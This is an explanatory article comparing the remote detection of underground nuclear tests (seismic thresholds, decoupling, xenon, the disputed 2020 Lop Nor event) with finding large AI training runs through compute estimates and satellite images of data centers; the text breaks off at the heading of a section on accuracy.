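# Can a large AI training run be detected from outside as reliably as a nuclear test?

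## What would it mean to see a nuclear test or a training run from outside?

In a nuclear test, a state explodes a nuclear device to learn whether and how well it works. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to fit a large body of data. A government may want to keep either activity on its territory secret. The United States began monitoring foreign nuclear tests before any treaty limited them. An international sensor network now gives its member states data on suspicious tremors, but no such network exists for training runs.

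The comparison comes from arms control, where states could accept limits on nuclear testing partly because each expected to notice if another broke them. In 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union gave up tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. A later US-Soviet treaty capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons (kt), the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, would ban all tests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that these treaties have relied mostly on distant sensors and that there are no clear cases of violation, though that could also mean that few parties tried. He expects an AI agreement to need a quick and reliable way to catch violators too. Some proposals already depend on such detection. *Toward a Global Regime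 for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes enforcing limits on training with chip tracking and audits of data centers, and potentially with satellites and energy data to flag unauthorized clusters.

Baker places more hope in mechanisms built into AI chips, and in inspectors who check them, than in distant sensors. This is closer to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of nuclear material in states that have promised not to build weapons. But the IAEA's history is also a reason to want detection from outside. Its earlier system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections.

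### An event and a facility

The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that a nuclear device releases its energy and radioactive debris in a small fraction of a second, and that traces of both travel outward as seismic waves through rock, sound through water and air, and gas on the wind. The energy released is the explosion's yield, and one kiloton is about 1.16 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

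The size of a training run is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and developers have trained dozens of models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, needs the same sort of chips, often in the same buildings.

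Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, describes buildings that work much like other data centers but pack computing power far more densely. A current rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times what a rack in other data centers commonly draws. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid carries it to large outdoor cooling machines that satellites can photograph.

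*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts detectability first among the properties that make computing power a practical point for governing AI, because large-scale training and deployment often take thousands of chips in a large, power-hungry data center. Since this reasoning covers both uses, it supports detecting the data center more than detecting training in particular. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, can train one model after another, and can run inference the rest of the time. An observer may know where the site is long before a training run begins and still be unable to tell whether one is under way.

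### How large a training run is

An H100 chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips in a training run spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the run gets 40% of the maximum, each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip contributes about 3.1×10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 chips. At 1 kW of server power per chip, they draw 3.2 megawatts (MW) and use 6.9 GWh over the 2,160 hours. For a larger run of the same length, the number of chips, the power and the energy all grow in proportion to the FLOP.

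| Training run | H100 chips | Server power | Energy over 90 days | Explosion of equal energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | 3.2 MW | 6.9 GWh | about 6 kt |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 | 32 MW | 69 GWh | about 60 kt |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | about 161,000 | 161 MW | 347 GWh | about 300 kt |

A run of 10^26 FLOP may therefore use as much energy as a large bomb releases, but the bomb releases it in less than a microsecond and the run takes three months, nearly eight trillion times as long. Even the smallest run uses 6 kt of energy. Released in an underground explosion, that would be about thirty times the yield that seismic stations can detect from across the world. Spread over ninety days, it is a 3.2 MW load on the electricity supply and a stream of warm air. An explosion stands out sharply from the background, whereas an observer has to distinguish a training run from everything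 else that draws power around the clock.

The sizes in the table matter because they are near the limits under discussion. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposals, in which outright prohibitions start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the assumptions above, the lowest of these limits corresponds to about 320 chips and the highest to about 320,000. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above roughly 10 MW, a level that falls between the first and second rows of the table.

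The 40% is the least certain assumption; at 30%, every number in the table grows by a third. The power per chip is more certain, since Koopmanschap and Barten also put 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, though cooling adds to server power. The length of the run changes the power needed but not the total energy. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models, the most advanced of their day, have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimated that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, since a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Over nine months, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 11,000 chips and 11 MW, a third of what it needs over three months. A power reading therefore helps an observer estimate how fast a building is computing, but gives little information about the total computation unless the observer also knows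 how long the run lasted.

The amount of computing per megawatt also varies, since newer chips generally do more with each watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will reach 2×10^21 FLOP per second on a planned 1.2 gigawatts, or about 0.6 kW for each H100's worth of computing. It lists the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.6 kW each. Someone who knew the power capacity of these two sites but not which chips they used could misjudge their computing by a factor of two or three.

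The last row of the table matches the largest training run with a published estimate, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 161,000 in the table, which fits the assumptions here if the run lasted nearer five months than three. Many such estimates rely on information the developer disclosed, such as the number of parameters or the amount of data. Without it, Epoch AI can sometimes infer training compute from a model's test scores, though this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For several closed models, including OpenAI's o3, it gives no estimate, and the closed models of 2026 may also lack one. *Trends in AI*, from Epoch AI, reports that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so the largest run to date may well be bigger than Grok 4's and missing from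 every public list.

### From a signal to a responsible party

To show that someone broke a limit, an observer must complete four steps. Detection is noticing a signal that stands out from the background, and location is finding where it came from. Identification is working out what caused it, such as whether it was an explosion or an earthquake, or whether it was training or other computing. Attribution is establishing who was responsible.

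Specialists divide the chain into slightly different steps. In the US intelligence definitions that the National Research Council reprinted, identification establishes only that an event was an explosion. A separate step, characterization, determines whether it was nuclear, using debris or signatures that satellites record. Organizations use these words inconsistently, according to the same glossary, so a claim that a network "detects" one-kiloton explosions can mean that it registers a tremor or that analysts can tell what caused it.

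For an underground test, each step helps the next. Analysts work out which recordings from different stations belong to one event, then search for the place and time of origin that best fit when the waves arrived. A source definitely deeper than about 10 km is unlikely to be an explosion, so locating an event helps identify it. If the location is well inside one country, it is also strong evidence of who was responsible.

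With a training run, an observer can complete some of the steps without the others. A satellite image can show that a building exists and where it is. Sales records can show that a company owns many chips without showing where they are. To identify a training run, an observer must establish that the building is a data center, that it holds AI chips, and that the chips are training a model rather than serving one. Attribution can fail even when the data center is well known. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the chips in a finished data center, and according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), some of the largest developers mainly rent their computing from other companies. The tenant may also come from a different country than the one where the data center is located.

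Every step has a detection threshold, the smallest event that a method finds with a stated probability. The National Research Council's thresholds for seismic monitoring are set at a 90% chance of detection at enough stations to estimate a location. Stations far from the source often need a stronger signal to identify an event than to detect it, so some events can be detected but not identified. A comparable threshold for AI would also need a stated probability, for example the power draw above which a method finds nine in ten sites. Finding out what the chips are doing would need a separate and probably higher threshold.

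The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that a method wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold to catch smaller events brings in more innocent ones, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms. About 21 seismic events above magnitude 4 occur worldwide each day, and the number rises about tenfold for each unit of magnitude below that. This makes about 77,000 events a year above magnitude 3, of which a method with a false-alarm rate of just 1% would wrongly flag about 770. For training, the innocent cases are data centers doing other work and ordinary buildings that need a lot of cooling or steady power. Because buildings stay in place, an observer can return to a doubtful one for months, while a seismic station has only one chance to record a tremor.

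### What the host has to allow

Only some of this evidence can be collected without the host country's consent. Arms controllers use the phrase "national technical means" for the satellites, radars and other equipment that one state uses to watch another from a distance. Baker includes the International Monitoring System, the test-ban treaty's network of more than 300 planned stations, under that heading. The National Research Council keeps the two apart, which makes some sense because countries host the treaty's stations by agreement and all its member states can access the data. The distinction matters little to a government trying to hide a test, since refusing to host a station doesn't stop seismic waves from reaching stations in other countries. On-site inspections, by contrast, would become possible only if the treaty entered into force.

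Methods of finding a data center also differ in how much cooperation they need from the host country. Koopmanschap and Barten class satellite images as something a state can gather alone, while aircraft need access to airspace and electricity records need a cooperative utility. Building permits and company documents help only where the host lets them become public. Full consent allows much more, and Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss inspections for hidden clusters, cameras inside data centers, and checks of building designs for concealed rooms, the last of which follows an IAEA practice. Such access could help establish what the chips are doing, which a photograph of the roof cannot show, but it is also the access an evader has most reason to refuse.

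States can also agree not to interfere with monitoring from a distance. Some US-Russian arms treaties banned interference with the other side's satellites, including jamming them or hiding mobile missiles under nets. The chief American negotiator of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, recalled this as one of the easiest points to settle. The National Research Council judged American monitoring superior to the test-ban treaty's network, but found that secrecy limits its use in diplomacy because the United States cannot freely show others what it knows. By contrast, Epoch AI identified the cooling equipment at Abilene in commercial satellite images that anyone can look at.

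## How small a nuclear test can be detected, and what does hiding one cost?

The detection threshold for an underground nuclear test is well under one kiloton anywhere in the world if the tester doesn't try to hide it. In theory, a state that wants to test in secret can raise that threshold many times over by firing the device inside a large underground cavity. Much of the long argument over whether anyone could verify a test ban has been about how much a cavity would raise the threshold in practice.

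### What each signal adds

The treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) is designed to have 321 stations, with 170 to record seismic waves, 80 to sample the air for radioactive material, 60 to detect very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 to monitor the oceans. The National Research Council counted 264 of the network's 337 facilities (the stations plus 16 laboratories) as certified in February 2011, up from three in October 2000. The facilities send data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which locates events and screens out those that clearly resemble earthquakes. The treaty leaves member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

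A nuclear test in the air or the sea is very hard to hide. Air samplers of the kind the IMS uses can easily detect a one-ton atmospheric explosion, and the CTBTO calculates that the network has, on average, a 97% chance of detecting radioactive particles from a one-kiloton atmospheric explosion within two weeks. The detection threshold in water is 10 tons or less worldwide and below one ton in most of the oceans. American satellites, which are not part of the IMS, also monitor for the flash and electromagnetic pulse of an explosion in the air or in space. Every known test since China's last atmospheric explosion in 1980 has been underground, where detection is hardest.

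The first sign of an underground test is usually seismic. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong P-waves, the fast compression waves that reach a station first. In an earthquake, two masses of rock typically slide past each other, which produces more of the slower, side-to-side S-waves and more surface waves. Stations thousands of kilometers away can tell the two apart by their surface waves, which are stronger for a shallow earthquake than for an explosion that sends equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. In small events, background noise hides the surface waves, so analysts need "regional" stations, within about 1,600 km, to compare P-waves with S-waves at high frequencies.

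Scientific American's *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing* describes how this second comparison helped settle a suspicion in 1997, when stations recorded a magnitude 3.5 tremor under the Kara Sea, near Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. The surface waves were too weak to measure reliably, but the ratio of P-waves to S-waves, together with a small aftershock, pointed to an earthquake. The long-distance method wrongly suggested that three mine collapses, one in Germany in 1989 and two in Russia and the United States in 1995, were explosions. Seismologists corrected the mistake by looking at the first movement of the ground, which was toward the source, whereas an explosion would have pushed it away.

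Seismic waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because chemical explosives shake the ground in much the same way. Seismologist Thorne Lay told Science News, in *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here's how we'd know*, that chemical blasts above magnitude 6 are very difficult to arrange. For anything smaller, confirmation depends on radioactive material that only a nuclear explosion releases. Xenon gas is especially useful because it hardly reacts with anything, so a tester has trouble keeping it underground. Some may escape at once through cracks, and more can seep out over weeks or months. The proportions of different isotopes help analysts tell whether the gas came from a test or a reactor and estimate when the explosion happened. Analysts also use weather models to trace the gas back toward its source.

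Gas is a less dependable signal than ground motion, though. If a tenth of the xenon from a one-kiloton underground test escaped promptly, a network of 39 xenon stations would have an 88% chance, on average, of detecting it within two weeks, but not every test leaks that much. The National Research Council estimated that prompt leaks may be detectable off site in at least half of underground tests of about one kiloton or more, even when experienced testers carry them out. Innocent sources, such as reactors that make medical isotopes, also cause a few of the network's highest-level radioactivity alerts each year. Finding no xenon is therefore weak evidence that no test took place, and analysts need to consider other sources when they do find it.

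Using several detection methods together makes a nuclear test harder to hide. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) observed that a state planning a secret test has to keep every type of signal low at the same time, and that a measure that weakens one may do nothing about another.

### The smallest explosion that stations can find

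Seismologists express the size of a tremor as a magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold difference in the amplitude of the waves. From past tests they know roughly how magnitude grows with yield. For hard rock that transmits waves well, such as that of eastern Kazakhstan and of Lop Nor, China's test site, the National Research Council gives this relation, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

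*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(*Y*)

For a yield of *Y* kilotons, the formula magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(*Y*) gives 4.45 for a one-kiloton explosion and 5.2 for ten kilotons. A detection threshold of magnitude 3.5, for example, corresponds to log₁₀(*Y*) = (3.5 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −1.27, so *Y* is about 0.05 kt, or 50 tons.

The 50-ton figure is probably too low. The coefficient of 0.75 comes from tests above about one kiloton, which testers buried deeper as yields rose to keep radioactive material underground. Explosions of different yields at the same depth follow a coefficient of 1.0. Very small tests are unlikely to follow the earlier pattern of depths, so the committee used 1.0 for magnitudes below 4, which raises the estimate to about 110 tons. The estimate also depends on the rock. In Nevada, where waves travel less well, the constant is 4.05 instead of 4.45, and a tremor of magnitude 4.45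 would mean an explosion of more than three kilotons.

The committee estimated the network's performance as of late 2007, when 38 of the 50 primary seismic stations were sending data. With 90% probability, at least three of those stations would record any event above magnitude 3.8 anywhere in the world. That magnitude corresponds to an explosion of 0.22 kt in rock that transmits seismic waves well, and 0.56 kt in rock that transmits them less well. In Asia, Europe and North Africa, the threshold was magnitude 3.4, or 0.09 to 0.22 kt. The committee expected the completed network to lower these thresholds by 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units in Asia and much of Africa.

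Regional stations can detect considerably smaller explosions, down to about magnitude 2.8, or 20 tons, where they are close enough and seismologists have calibrated them to the local rock. The threshold is between 5 and 15 tons at Novaya Zemlya, which American and Norwegian scientists have monitored together. Many of the useful stations belong to networks that governments and universities built to study earthquakes, so coverage tends to improve for reasons unrelated to arms control.

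The CTBTO's own public claim is more cautious. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said in a 2026 statement that the IMS can detect events consistent with nuclear tests of 500 metric tons (0.5 kt) or more, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. This is close to the 0.56 kt that the 2012 committee calculated for the least favorable rock. By Lay's rule of thumb, seismologists can tell an explosion from an earthquake anywhere in the world down to about magnitude 4, or roughly one kiloton, and down to much less at well-studied test sites.

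### What North Korea's tests showed

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons this century, with six underground explosions between 2006 and 2017. These tests are a good check on the instruments, but they provide little evidence about evasion because North Korea announced them. Detection was also easier because earthquakes above magnitude 4 occur in North Korea only once every few years and its neighbors maintain dense seismic networks.

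The first test, on 9 October 2006, registered magnitude 4.1 at 22 IMS stations. The formula above gives a yield of about a third of a kiloton, and American intelligence also assessed it at less than one kiloton. An air sample collected two days later contained radioactive debris. About two weeks after the test, the IMS station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon, as did a Swedish team working in South Korea. Scientific American described the leak as reassuring because the terrain suggests that the device was buried deeper than most others of its size.

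The second test, in May 2009, was larger. It measured magnitude 4.5 and was recorded at 61 IMS stations, but nobody reported any radioactive material. The US Director of National Intelligence had said in 2006 that debris "confirms" a nuclear explosion. In 2009 the Director said only that North Korea had "probably" conducted one. The National Research Council suggested that a larger explosion may be easier to contain, because it can squeeze the surrounding rock into a better seal. If so, a tester who chooses a smaller device to weaken the seismic signal may increase the risk of a leak. The conversion from magnitude to yield is also rough. For the 2009 test, the formula gives 1.2 kt, while American intelligence estimated a few kilotons.

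Seismic identification of North Korea's nuclear tests was less secure than Science News suggests when it credits both tremors and radioactive isotopes with identifying them quickly. The CTBTO's screening rule, which compares surface waves with waves through the Earth's interior, nearly screened out the 2006 and 2009 explosions as earthquakes, and the organization adopted a new rule in 2010. In 2017, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?*, several established methods failed to identify a North Korean test of between 100 and 370 kilotons.

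According to the society's press release, Mark Hoggard and colleagues at the Australian National University and Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, have developed a new method for telling explosions from earthquakes. They modeled how rock deforms at the source of each, then calculated which pattern better matched each recorded event. Their data covered 140 known American explosions and 1,149 earthquakes. The share of explosions classified correctly rose from 82% to 99%, reducing the number missed from about 25 to one or two. The method also identified all six North Korean tests.

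This is a large improvement, but the release's headline overstates it by calling underground tests "99% detectable". Hoggard's team classified events that instruments had already recorded clearly, so the result doesn't apply to explosions too weak to record. Most of the American tests took place in Nevada, where the seismic record is unusually thorough, and six explosions at one North Korean site are a small sample from elsewhere. The 99% is also only the share of explosions identified correctly, and the release gives no rate for earthquakes mistaken for explosions.

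### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

A nuclear device that explodes in close contact with rock crushes and shakes the rock. If the same device explodes in a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside, and the walls flex without breaking. Specialists call this decoupling and measure it with the decoupling factor, which is the true yield divided by the yield estimated from the seismic waves.

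The best evidence comes from two experiments in a Mississippi salt dome. In 1964 the United States set off Salmon, a 5.3 kt explosion that left a cavity in the salt. Two years later it fired Sterling, a 0.38 kt device, inside that cavity. Sterling's seismic waves were as weak as those of an ordinary explosion of about 5.4 tons, a decoupling factor of about 70.

Applied to a threshold of magnitude 3.5, a factor of 70 would raise the yield that an evader could hide from 0.05 kt to about 4 kt. With the coefficient of 1.0 for small explosions, the figure is about 8 kt. The National Research Council made the same kind of calculation for real networks, assuming a factor of 70 in salt and of 20 to 40 in hard rock:

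| Stations | Chance of detection | Magnitude | No cavity | Cavity in hard rock | Cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 90% | 3.4 | 0.09 kt | 1.7–3.6 kt | 6.2 kt |
| Distant | 10% | 3.0 | 0.04 kt | 0.7–1.4 kt | 2.5 kt |
| Regional | 90% | 2.8 | 0.02 kt | 0.4–0.9 kt | 1.6 kt |
| Regional | 10% | 2.2 | 0.006 kt | 0.1–0.2 kt | 0.4 kt |

The figures for distant stations apply to Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, in rock that transmits seismic waves well. The committee warned against taking the table as a guide to what an evader could really do, because no experience supports a factor of 70 for explosions as large as a kiloton.

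The rows with a 10% chance of detection matter most to an evader, who wants to be confident that a test will go unnoticed. The 90% threshold is more useful to an observer who wants to be confident of catching one. An evader has to cut the yield to roughly a third to lower the chance of detection from 90% to 10%. Even then, the risk grows with each test. A state with a 90% chance of hiding one test has an 81% chance of hiding two and a 73% chance of hiding three, and states have historically needed several tests to gain confidence in a new weapon.

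The evader also needs a cavity. The only two nuclear explosions known to have been decoupled, Sterling and a Soviet test at Azgir in 1976, used cavities left by much larger nuclear explosions. An evader could not repeat that now without the IMS detecting the first explosion. Digging a cavity avoids that explosion, but the volume required grows in proportion to the yield. A bigger explosion must also be deeper to contain the gas, and large, deep cavities are more likely to collapse before anyone can use them. The evader would also have to hide the excavated material from satellites, according to Scientific American. The evader could instead dissolve a cavity out of salt, but few places have suitable salt domes, and the National Research Council believed that intelligence agencies would probably notice the work.

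Testing in a cavity can make gas more likely to leak. An ordinary underground explosion heats and crushes the surrounding rock, which helps seal the gas in, but a fully decoupled one leaves the cavity walls intact, with their natural cracks and joints still open. An evader who weakens the seismic signal this way may therefore release the xenon that confirms the explosion was nuclear.

The evader also can't be sure how well decoupling will muffle the explosion. At Azgir, where the yield was above one kiloton, the decoupling factor was only 10 to 20. Calculations have predicted factors between 1.8 and 4 times as high as those measured. Nobody is known to have decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock, so the range of 20 to 40 comes from chemical explosions of about 10 tons at most. Decoupling also works less well at the high frequencies that regional stations record. A cautious evader would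 have to plan for the low end of the range, and trying the method first would also risk discovery.

For these reasons the committee concluded that an evader in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below one kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection at 10% or less. A 70-kiloton explosion cannot be fully decoupled, so the committee did not believe the frequent claim that decoupling could make one look like a one-kiloton test.

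Experts have argued over these limits for decades. In 1982, Sykes argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that seismic networks could identify even small secret explosions despite extreme efforts to hide them. The Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* objects that even a complete IMS will miss explosions below a certain yield. Citing the 2012 committee, it puts that yield at a few kilotons worldwide and at most a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites. The objection is correct in principle, but those numbers are the committee's limits for tests that an evader has tried to hide. The thresholds are many times lower for tests without a cavity or other cover.

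### Hiding behind other tremors

An evader might also set off a nuclear test near a mine, hoping it would pass for one of the mine's large chemical explosions. The National Research Council considered this less credible in 2012 than its predecessors had ten years earlier. Mines fire their charges in rapid sequence to break rock more effectively, and seismologists can distinguish such a sequence from a single large blast. To stay hidden, the nuclear explosion would need less than a tenth of the yield of the mining explosions, which limits it to at most 10 to 50 tons. Frequent blasting also helps seismologists learn how seismic waves travel through the area.

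Earthquakes may hide underground explosions better than experts had assumed. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) describes how Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos tested this with recordings from the Nevada test site. Too few explosions have coincided with earthquakes to study directly, and simulating the high-frequency waves of a small explosion involves too many unknowns, so the team reduced the amplitude of real explosion recordings to imitate smaller explosions and inserted them into recordings of natural earthquakes. They then ran a sensitive detector that searches several channels of data for a known pattern of waves.

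The detector picked up a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time when it occurred alone, but 37% of the time when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 km of it. In a related analysis of earthquake swarms, in which many similar tremors follow one another, overlapping signals cut detection from 92% to 16%, so catalogs of small earthquakes may be missing many events.

The finding contradicts a 2012 report that had ruled out this kind of masking, and it implies that a detection threshold measured in quiet conditions is too low for a region with frequent small earthquakes. Its use to an evader is limited, however. The explosion in the study had about a fiftieth of the yield that distant IMS stations can detect in Asia or Europe, so the result does not show that an earthquake would hide a test of several hundred tons. And because earthquakes can't be scheduled, a tester would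 have to keep a device ready and fire it within a minute or two of a suitable tremor, or rely on luck. Carmichael described the work as a way to calculate the probability of detection, which analysts would use together with other evidence such as radioactive gas.

### The disputed event of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. The Deccan Chronicle reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, based the charge on a signal of magnitude 2.75 at a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km away. Yeaw said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts and there was "very little possibility" of anything other than a single explosion. NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that another American official, Thomas DiNanno, called the event a "yield-producing" nuclear explosion and said China had used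 decoupling to hide it.

The station belongs to the IMS, but the CTBTO did not endorse the accusation. Floyd said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500 tons at which the system can detect events consistent with a nuclear test. He said that with those data alone, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence." A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegation "entirely unfounded" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume testing. President Trump had called for American tests some months earlier, and his administration was pressing China to join talks on a new arms treaty. China has its own reason to deny a test, since it has signed the ban.

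The formula for Lop Nor, with the coefficient for small explosions, gives a yield of about 20 tons for magnitude 2.75. If the device was in a hard-rock cavity with a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, its true yield would have been about 400 to 800 tons. That roughly matches the range in which the 2012 committee considered evasion credible, so the American account is physically possible. But the calculation assumes decoupling, so it isn't evidence that decoupling occurred. A small earthquake or a chemical explosion could also have produced a signal of that size.

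The two events do not settle whether a nuclear test took place. An aftershock helped to show that the 1997 tremor under the Kara Sea was an earthquake, but the National Research Council expects underground explosions of 0.1 to 1 kt to cause aftershocks too. Both sides' public statements refer to recordings at one station, while the committee's detection thresholds require three. Yeaw said that he had looked at additional data, and the United States may hold unreleased classified evidence. Radioactive gas would have been the most decisive evidence, but the relevant isotopes of xenon and argon have half-lives of 35 days or less and would have decayed away by 2026, more than five years after the event.

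On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment that the Energy Department said would help detect low-yield nuclear explosions (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test and connects it to the allegations against China. Such experiments can improve estimates of decoupling, but chemical explosives are an imperfect substitute because they concentrate their energy less than a nuclear device does.

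### What a very small test is worth

No network can detect explosions of every size. Supporters of the treaty therefore argue that monitoring only has to detect tests large enough to have significant military value. President Eisenhower was willing to accept a complete ban in the 1950s, when monitoring could miss tests of up to a few kilotons. The present network does well by that standard, but the argument depends on how much a weapons program can learn from tests that could still go undetected.

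How useful a small test is depends on the tester's experience. An inexperienced state can build a simple fission bomb without testing, and Scientific American, citing the 2002 academy report, says that a one-kiloton test would be of little use to a country trying to develop larger weapons. A single small test could still be valuable to a new nuclear state that wants to confirm that an implosion design works, an example the National Research Council gives, as the United States did with its first test in 1945. An established nuclear power might use one test to check the repair of a known fault. Advanced new designs like those the United States once explored would need several multi-kiloton tests, which the IMS would probably detect.

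Russia and China, the countries most capable of hiding a test, already have working arsenals. The committee thought that Russia could use small secret tests to modernize its weapons or develop new low-yield ones, but was less sure what China would gain. It identified no benefit to either country that would require the United States to resume testing. That judgment is about American security, and a neighbor of Russia's might weigh new low-yield weapons differently.

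The smallest nuclear tests are hydronuclear tests, which release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. During the 1958–1961 testing moratorium, American laboratories carried out 46 to check that an accident would not set off weapons already in production. The largest released as much nuclear energy as about five grams of TNT. The Soviet Union conducted around 90 and made them a more regular part of weapons development. The committee could not identify any significant advantage to a state from tests under one ton of TNT, though it said they might help Russia maintain its existing weapons.

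The treaty's ban is also hardest to check for these tests. The treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion but does not define one in technical terms. The US State Department holds that every party to the negotiations understood the ban to mean zero yield. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, left experiments with yields of less than one ton out of his catalog of Soviet tests because he regarded them as laboratory work.

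Even if all governments agreed on a zero-yield limit, no remote instrument could verify it. The treaty allows subcritical tests, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A hydronuclear test goes slightly past that point. If conducted underground in a strong steel vessel, it would probably produce no signal that a distant station could record. Instruments at the site would register the chemical explosion in both kinds of test and might have difficulty detecting the small nuclear contribution. Russia and China remain active at their old test sites, and the National Research Council concluded that nobody without access could rule out very small nuclear tests at either one.

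## Can satellites find the data center where a model is trained?

Satellites can photograph any conventional data center large enough to train a leading model, and analysts can estimate from the images how much power its computers can use. So far they have mostly done this for sites that companies announced or reporters wrote about. An unpublicized site is harder to find, especially below about 10 MW, and images don't show whether the chips inside are training a model or doing other work.

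### From cleared land to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the fullest public account of the procedure, explaining how the institute builds its database of AI data centers. Analysts start with a lead, usually a news report, a company statement or an entry in another database. Sometimes the lead is vague, as when they read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

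A modern AI data center can be told apart from other big, pale, flat-roofed buildings, such as warehouses and factories, by the combination of equipment outside it: rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators along the wall, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside a building. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the policy research group Federation of American Scientists, adds that a building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

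The European Sentinel-2 satellite takes free and frequent images in which each pixel covers 10 meters, enough to see land clearing and new roofs. To count cooling fans, analysts need to buy images from commercial suppliers with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Builders install the cooling after the frame, roof and walls, so early images can show that a large facility is being built but reveal little about its computing capacity.

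Cooling matters so much because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the institute, called it "a very useful clue" to power consumption in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It then estimates the IT power, meaning the power available to the servers and network equipment:

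IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI normally calculates the power capacity of the whole site by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. A permit for the site gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute carry away about 4.4 kW of heat, so that flow would remove roughly 212 MW.

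In the last step, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the building's IT power by the power needed per chip. The power per chip includes a share of the servers and other equipment, which brings it to about 1.74 times the chip's own rating. A building with 100 MW of IT power and chips rated at 1 kW would therefore hold about 57,000 chips. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, analysts infer it from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

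That inference can matter as much as the fan count. Chinese chips widen the range already seen between Abilene and New Carlisle. A Huawei site at Horinger in northern China uses Huawei's own chips and needs about 2.1 kW of IT power for each H100-equivalent.

### How accurate the estimates are

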